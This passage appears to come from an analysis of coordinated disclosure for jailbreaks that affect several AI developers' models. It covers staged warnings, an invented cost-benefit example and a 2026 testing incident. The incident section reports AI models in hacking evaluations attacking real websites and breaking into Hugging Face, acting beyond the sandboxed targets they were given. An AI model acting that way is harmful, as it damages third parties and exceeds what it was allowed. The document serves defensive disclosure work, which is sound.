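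An institute has ties to the rest of its government. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls on Fable 5, and AISI shares some of its work with other government agencies. Before sending the prompt, a finder should ask who else will see it, whether the institute can keep it from other agencies, and what would require the institute to pass the jailbreak on. If the institute can't answer, the finder could still send it the test results without the prompt.

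Under the inclusion rule described earlier, an office that can neither repair a model nor test a repair has a weak case for receiving the full jailbreak during the embargo. A finance ministry worried about attacks on banks, for example, needs to know what kind of attack has become easier and when the fixes will be ready, and it can act on that information without being able to reproduce the jailbreak.

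A government may hear of a jailbreak even if the finder doesn't tell it. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify "appropriate government counterparts" and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It also promised to take part in a government vulnerability clearinghouse, which President Trump had ordered on June 2. Axios expected the clearinghouse to sort reports about jailbreaks, but noted doubts about how much security expertise the administration still had.

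Anthropic's promise is narrower than China's rules because it covers only significant findings and sets no fixed deadline. Still, a finder in Paris or Beijing might worry that a report to Anthropic would reach the NSA, much as an American might worry that a report to DeepSeek would reach the Ministry of State Security. Finders can ask developers in any country which government offices will see the report and how soon.

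## Warning parties in stages: a worked example

A finder can vary the timing and detail of a warning by recipient. Companies that need weeks to fix the problem get the working prompt immediately. Others get less information, or get it later, when a leak would do less harm. This staging is the main compromise between a short notification list and a long one.

### Notice, description and full prompt

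In a notice, the finder tells a company only that its model has a flaw, when publication will follow and whom to contact. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in many companies' software, has published similar notices since July 2025, within about a week of reporting each flaw. Entries in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) list the company, the product, the report date and when the 90-day deadline expires. The team leaves out technical details and attack code, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*. Willis (2025), announcing the policy, pointed out that a fix to a component doesn't protect users until it reaches their devices.

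A company can use a notice to free up staff and prepare for questions, but not to fix anything. If the notice leaks, attackers learn little more than which model to probe. But anyone with a chatbot account can probe it, so the finder should send each notice privately and name only the recipient's models.

A description adds the general method, the safeguard that fails and the test results. A developer can use it to try similar attacks on its own model, search its records for them and tighten its filters, but may still be unable to reproduce the finding. According to Anthropic, the US government gave it only verbal evidence of the Fable 5 jailbreak in June, and the company reviewed a report that it believed was the source. If a description leaks, a skilled attacker may be able to rebuild the jailbreak, and the test results show which model to try first.

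The full prompt, ideally with several variants, lets a developer reproduce the jailbreak, train a filter on it and test the fix. If the prompt leaks, unskilled attackers can use it the same day.

### An invented case

Every party and number in this example is invented. A researcher finds a plain-language jailbreak that works on models from two closed developers, one large and one smaller. It also works on models from three open-weight developers, one American, one European and one Chinese. One hosting platform runs the open-weight models for customers, and another only stores the files. A reseller offers the large closed developer's model. The researcher plans to publish after 45 days, in enough detail for attackers to rebuild the prompt.

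Exposure in the table is the harm, in arbitrary units, that attackers would do each day through a party's service if they had the prompt and the service had no fix.

| Party | Exposure per day | Chance of a fix | Days needed | Chance of a leak | Harm a warning prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed developer | 6, including 1 through the reseller | 90% | 20 | 2% | 108 |
| Smaller closed developer | 2 | 80% | 30 | 2% | 48 |
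| American open-weight developer | 1 | 80% | 30 | 2% | 24 |
| European open-weight developer | 1 | 60% | 40 | 2% | 24 |
| Chinese open-weight developer | 1 | 80% | 15 | 10% | 12 |
| Platform that runs models | 1 | 70% | 10 | 3% | 7 |
| Platform that stores files | Near 0 | None | None | 3% | 0 |
| Reseller | Part of the large developer's 6 | None of its own | None | 5% | 0 |

A company that first hears of the jailbreak on publication day stays exposed until it finishes its repair. The last column therefore multiplies the daily exposure by the days the repair takes and the chance of a fix. For the smaller closed developer, that is 2 × 30 × 0.8, or 48 units.

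The figures for the open-weight developers cover only the services they run themselves. The European developer needs the most time because it has no filter yet. The Chinese developer already has one. Its 10% chance of a leak includes the possibility that it files the report with the government and an agency uses the prompt. The storage platform's exposure is close to zero because attackers don't need a jailbreak for a downloaded model.

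### Applying the inclusion rule

Under the inclusion rule, a warning should prevent more harm than it adds through the risk of a leak. Suppose any leak happens as soon as a recipient gets the prompt, and the repairs arrive on time. A leak on day 0 would then cause about 340 units of harm before publication: 120 through the large developer's model, 60 through the smaller one's, 70 through the American and European services, and 90 through the Chinese service and the platform that runs models, neither of which would have a fix until day 45.

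A 2% chance of losing 340 units is an expected loss of about 7 units. The two closed developers and the American and European developers would each prevent at least 24 units of loss, so all four should get the full prompt on day 0.

Warning the Chinese developer would prevent 12 units of harm, but sending it the prompt on day 0 would add about 30 units of expected harm from a leak. By day 30, three of the other developers should have their fixes, and only 15 days remain before publication. A leak would then cause about 40 units of harm, so the expected harm falls to about 4 and the warning is worth sending. On day 0, warning the platform that runs models would also add more expected harm than it prevents, about 9 units against 7. On day 35, it would prevent much more than it adds.

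These later warnings should depend on confirmed fixes as well as the date. If the large developer still had no fix on day 30, a leak would cause a loss of 130 units, and the expected loss from telling the Chinese developer would be about 13 units, more than the 12 that developer's fix would prevent. The researcher would do better to wait, even if that delayed publication.

In the meantime, the Chinese developer can get a notice on day 0 and a description on day 20. If a leaked description does a tenth as much harm as a leaked prompt, sending the description adds an expected loss of only about 1 unit. The description could easily save the developer a few days' work.

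The storage platform and the reseller don't need the prompt. A notice ten days before publication gives the platform time to contact people who have built services on the affected models. The reseller can use the time to ask the large developer whether the fix has reached its customers.

The table gives the resulting list, along with two variations.

| Party | Original case | Attackers can easily find it | Closed models give serious help with weapons |
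|---|---|---|---|
| Both closed developers | Full prompt, day 0 | Full prompt, day 0 | Full prompt, day 0 |
| American and European developers | Full prompt, day 0 | Full prompt, day 0 | Notice, day 0; full prompt, day 30 |
| Chinese developer | Notice, day 0; description, day 20; full prompt, day 30 | Full prompt, day 0 | Notice, day 0; description, day 30; full prompt, day 55 |
| Platform that runs models | Full prompt, day 35 | Full prompt, day 0 | Full prompt, day 60 |
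| Storage platform and reseller | Notice, day 35 | Notice, day 20 | Notice, day 60 |
| Public | Day 45 | Day 30 | Day 70, description only |

After subtracting the expected losses from leaks, the staged list in the original case prevents about 192 units of harm. Sending the full prompt on day 0 to all six companies that can make a fix would prevent about 169. Warning only the two closed developers would prevent about 142.

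Most of the gain over telling all six at once comes from assuming that the Chinese developer is five times as likely to leak as the other developers. If every recipient had a 2% chance of leaking, staging would prevent only about 4 units more than telling them all on day 0, which hardly justifies the extra work. Staging is worthwhile mainly when some recipients are much more likely to leak than others.

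### If attackers can easily find the jailbreak

Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a jailbreak the top score for discoverability if it is so easy to find that it is effectively public. Suppose there is a 75% chance that attackers find this one almost immediately and keep it secret.

In that case, making the Chinese developer wait until day 30 leaves its users exposed for up to 30 extra days, an expected loss of 18 units. Telling it on day 0 adds only about 7 units to the expected loss from a leak, since the secret is probably out already. Telling it on day 0 becomes the better choice once the chance of quiet rediscovery is slightly more than half. The same is true of the platform that runs models, so all six companies that can make a fix get the full prompt on day 0.

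The researcher can also publish sooner. By day 30, five of the six companies should be ready. Waiting longer would help the European developer's users only if attackers hadn't already found the jailbreak, and in this case they probably have.

### If it gives serious help with weapons

The list changes when some models become much more dangerous than others. Multiplying every exposure in the original case by ten would not change it, because both sides of the inclusion rule would grow by the same factor.

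Suppose the two closed models, once jailbroken, give serious help with making weapons, and the open-weight models can't. The exposure of the closed models, including sales through the reseller, then rises by a factor of ten, chosen arbitrarily. Anthropic's scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, but each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so a tenfold rise might correspond to one or two levels.

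A leak on day 0 would now cause a loss of about 2,000 units. Even a developer with a 2% chance of leaking would add an expected loss of nearly 40 units, more than the 24 that the American or European developer would prevent. Warnings to both should wait until the closed developers have confirmed their fixes, around day 30. The European developer then needs another 40 days, so publication moves to day 70.

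The researcher should also publish less detail. Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, they published only a combined figure for all the models they tested. They also suggest that researchers keep detailed evidence in a secure store for authorised reviewers and use timestamped submissions to preserve credit for their work. The researcher in this example could do the same with the full prompt.

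### Late warnings and head starts

A late warning can leave a developer too little time. If the Chinese developer in the original case needs 25 days instead of 15, a warning on day 30 leaves it exposed for ten days after publication, a loss of 10 units. Warning it on day 20 would avoid that but raise the expected loss from a leak from about 4 units to about 9. The earlier date is therefore better if the researcher thinks the developer is more likely than not to need the extra time. The best way to find out is to ask the developer, which has had a notice since day 0, how long its last filter update took.

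Real staggered warnings can be much less considered. CERT/CC gave X 17 days' notice of two jailbreaks and OpenAI 50, without explaining the difference.

The large closed developer in the example has its fix 25 days before publication. The early fix gives its users little extra protection while the jailbreak stays secret, because attackers don't have the prompt. But the developer could gain a commercial advantage by announcing the fix on day 20, while its competitors were still working on theirs. The announcement would also encourage attackers to try similar prompts on the other models. A common publication date is meant to prevent both problems, and an incident in 2026 gives some idea of what happens without one.

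### One testing mistake, four announcements

The company Irregular tests AI models' hacking skills for their developers. In some of its tests, the models were supposed to attack a simulated company without internet access, but the internet connection was on by mistake. In one test, the simulated company had the same name as a real website, and several models attacked the real one. This was a testing failure and involved no jailbreak, but several competing developers shared the problem and had to decide when to speak about it.

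| Developer | How it found out | First public statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Checked its own records on July 23 and 24 | July 30 |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | Irregular told it in late July | August 5, after a press report |
| Google | Irregular told it in late July | September 18, after a press report |

Anthropic found the problem first. It reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident on July 21, in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic told Irregular on July 27. Irregular contacted OpenAI two days later and also mentioned related incidents at other developers (OpenAI, 2026). Irregular said it had notified the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing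 mishap*, 2026).

Anthropic's statement named Irregular, so journalists knew which company to ask about. Irregular declined to say whether other developers had had incidents, but the others soon became public. Meta confirmed its incident a few hours after The Information reported it, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Google acknowledged its incident only when the Wall Street Journal was about to publish. According to a Journal passage quoted by Willison, Google had decided that no announcement was necessary because its model had done no harm and had stopped after identifying the targets as real.

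Disclosing early wasn't clearly an advantage. Anthropic could describe the incidents in its own words and list several ways they differed from OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, but the companies that disclosed also attracted scrutiny. In a letter to Meta dated August 7, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) welcomed the company's openness but raised concerns about testing unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Google, whose incidents weren't yet public, avoided that kind of attention for another six weeks.

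### Whether a common date would have helped

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* came out on August 14. The company wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not yet made any. If all four developers had agreed to publish that day, Anthropic would have spoken 15 days later than it did and Google 35 days earlier.

The main benefit of a joint announcement would have been to make it obvious from the start that the incidents had one cause, a supplier's badly configured test environment. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that they had looked like separate breakouts by different companies' models. Separate breakouts would mainly have raised concerns about what the models could do.

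Waiting would have delayed useful information. Anthropic urged other developers to review their tests, and its own review had begun because OpenAI went public quickly about Hugging Face. Waiting two weeks for the Irregular announcements would probably have done little harm if Anthropic had passed on its advice privately, but waiting seven weeks for the slowest company would have been harder to justify.

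The companies would also have had to agree on what the date covered. Irregular called the disclosures a single underlying issue. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents with a shared cause are not a single incident. Anthropic had reported three incidents, and only one involved the company name that Irregular discussed in detail. Developers affected by a cross-model jailbreak could disagree in the same way if one of them thought the prompt exploited a different weakness in its model.

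An early statement about a jailbreak would be more dangerous than the statements about Irregular's problem. Irregular says it had fixed that problem before Anthropic's announcement, so later statements didn't leave anyone open to attack through it. In the invented case, five of the six companies that could make a fix would still be unprotected if an announcement came on day 20.

### Who could enforce a date

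In the Irregular case, nobody had both the authority and the incentive to set a disclosure date for all four developers. Irregular knew about all four, but they were its customers, and it held back its account out of respect for their procedures. It has since called for clearer ways to coordinate across organisations. Testing companies could write a disclosure deadline into their contracts before the next incident.

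Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face break-in showed a need for better requirements to share information. But even a duty to report to a regulator wouldn't necessarily produce a common date for telling the public.

A finder can enforce a deadline without anyone's permission by publishing when it expires. Google Project Zero (2019) does this with software flaws. It publishes after 90 days or, if the company releases a fix sooner, 30 days after the fix. Under this rule, the Irregular problem would have become public by August 29, about three weeks before Google's statement.

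But a deadline sets only the latest date, and the greater danger with a staged warning is that somebody discloses the jailbreak too early. The finder's best leverage is to withhold the full prompt until a company agrees to the date in writing. A company that objects can be given just a notice, with the prompt following shortly before publication. This leverage is weaker over a large developer, because delaying its fix would leave many people exposed.

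A coordinator has more influence because it will also handle later cases. The US government's Gold Eagle program already receives reports of software flaws through VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). If the government extended the program to jailbreaks, it could be a natural place to manage common dates for them.

The finder should also plan for a company breaking the agreement and revealing the method early. If that happens, the finder should immediately send the full prompt to every remaining party that can make a fix, because attackers may already be trying to rebuild the prompt and little secrecy is left to protect.
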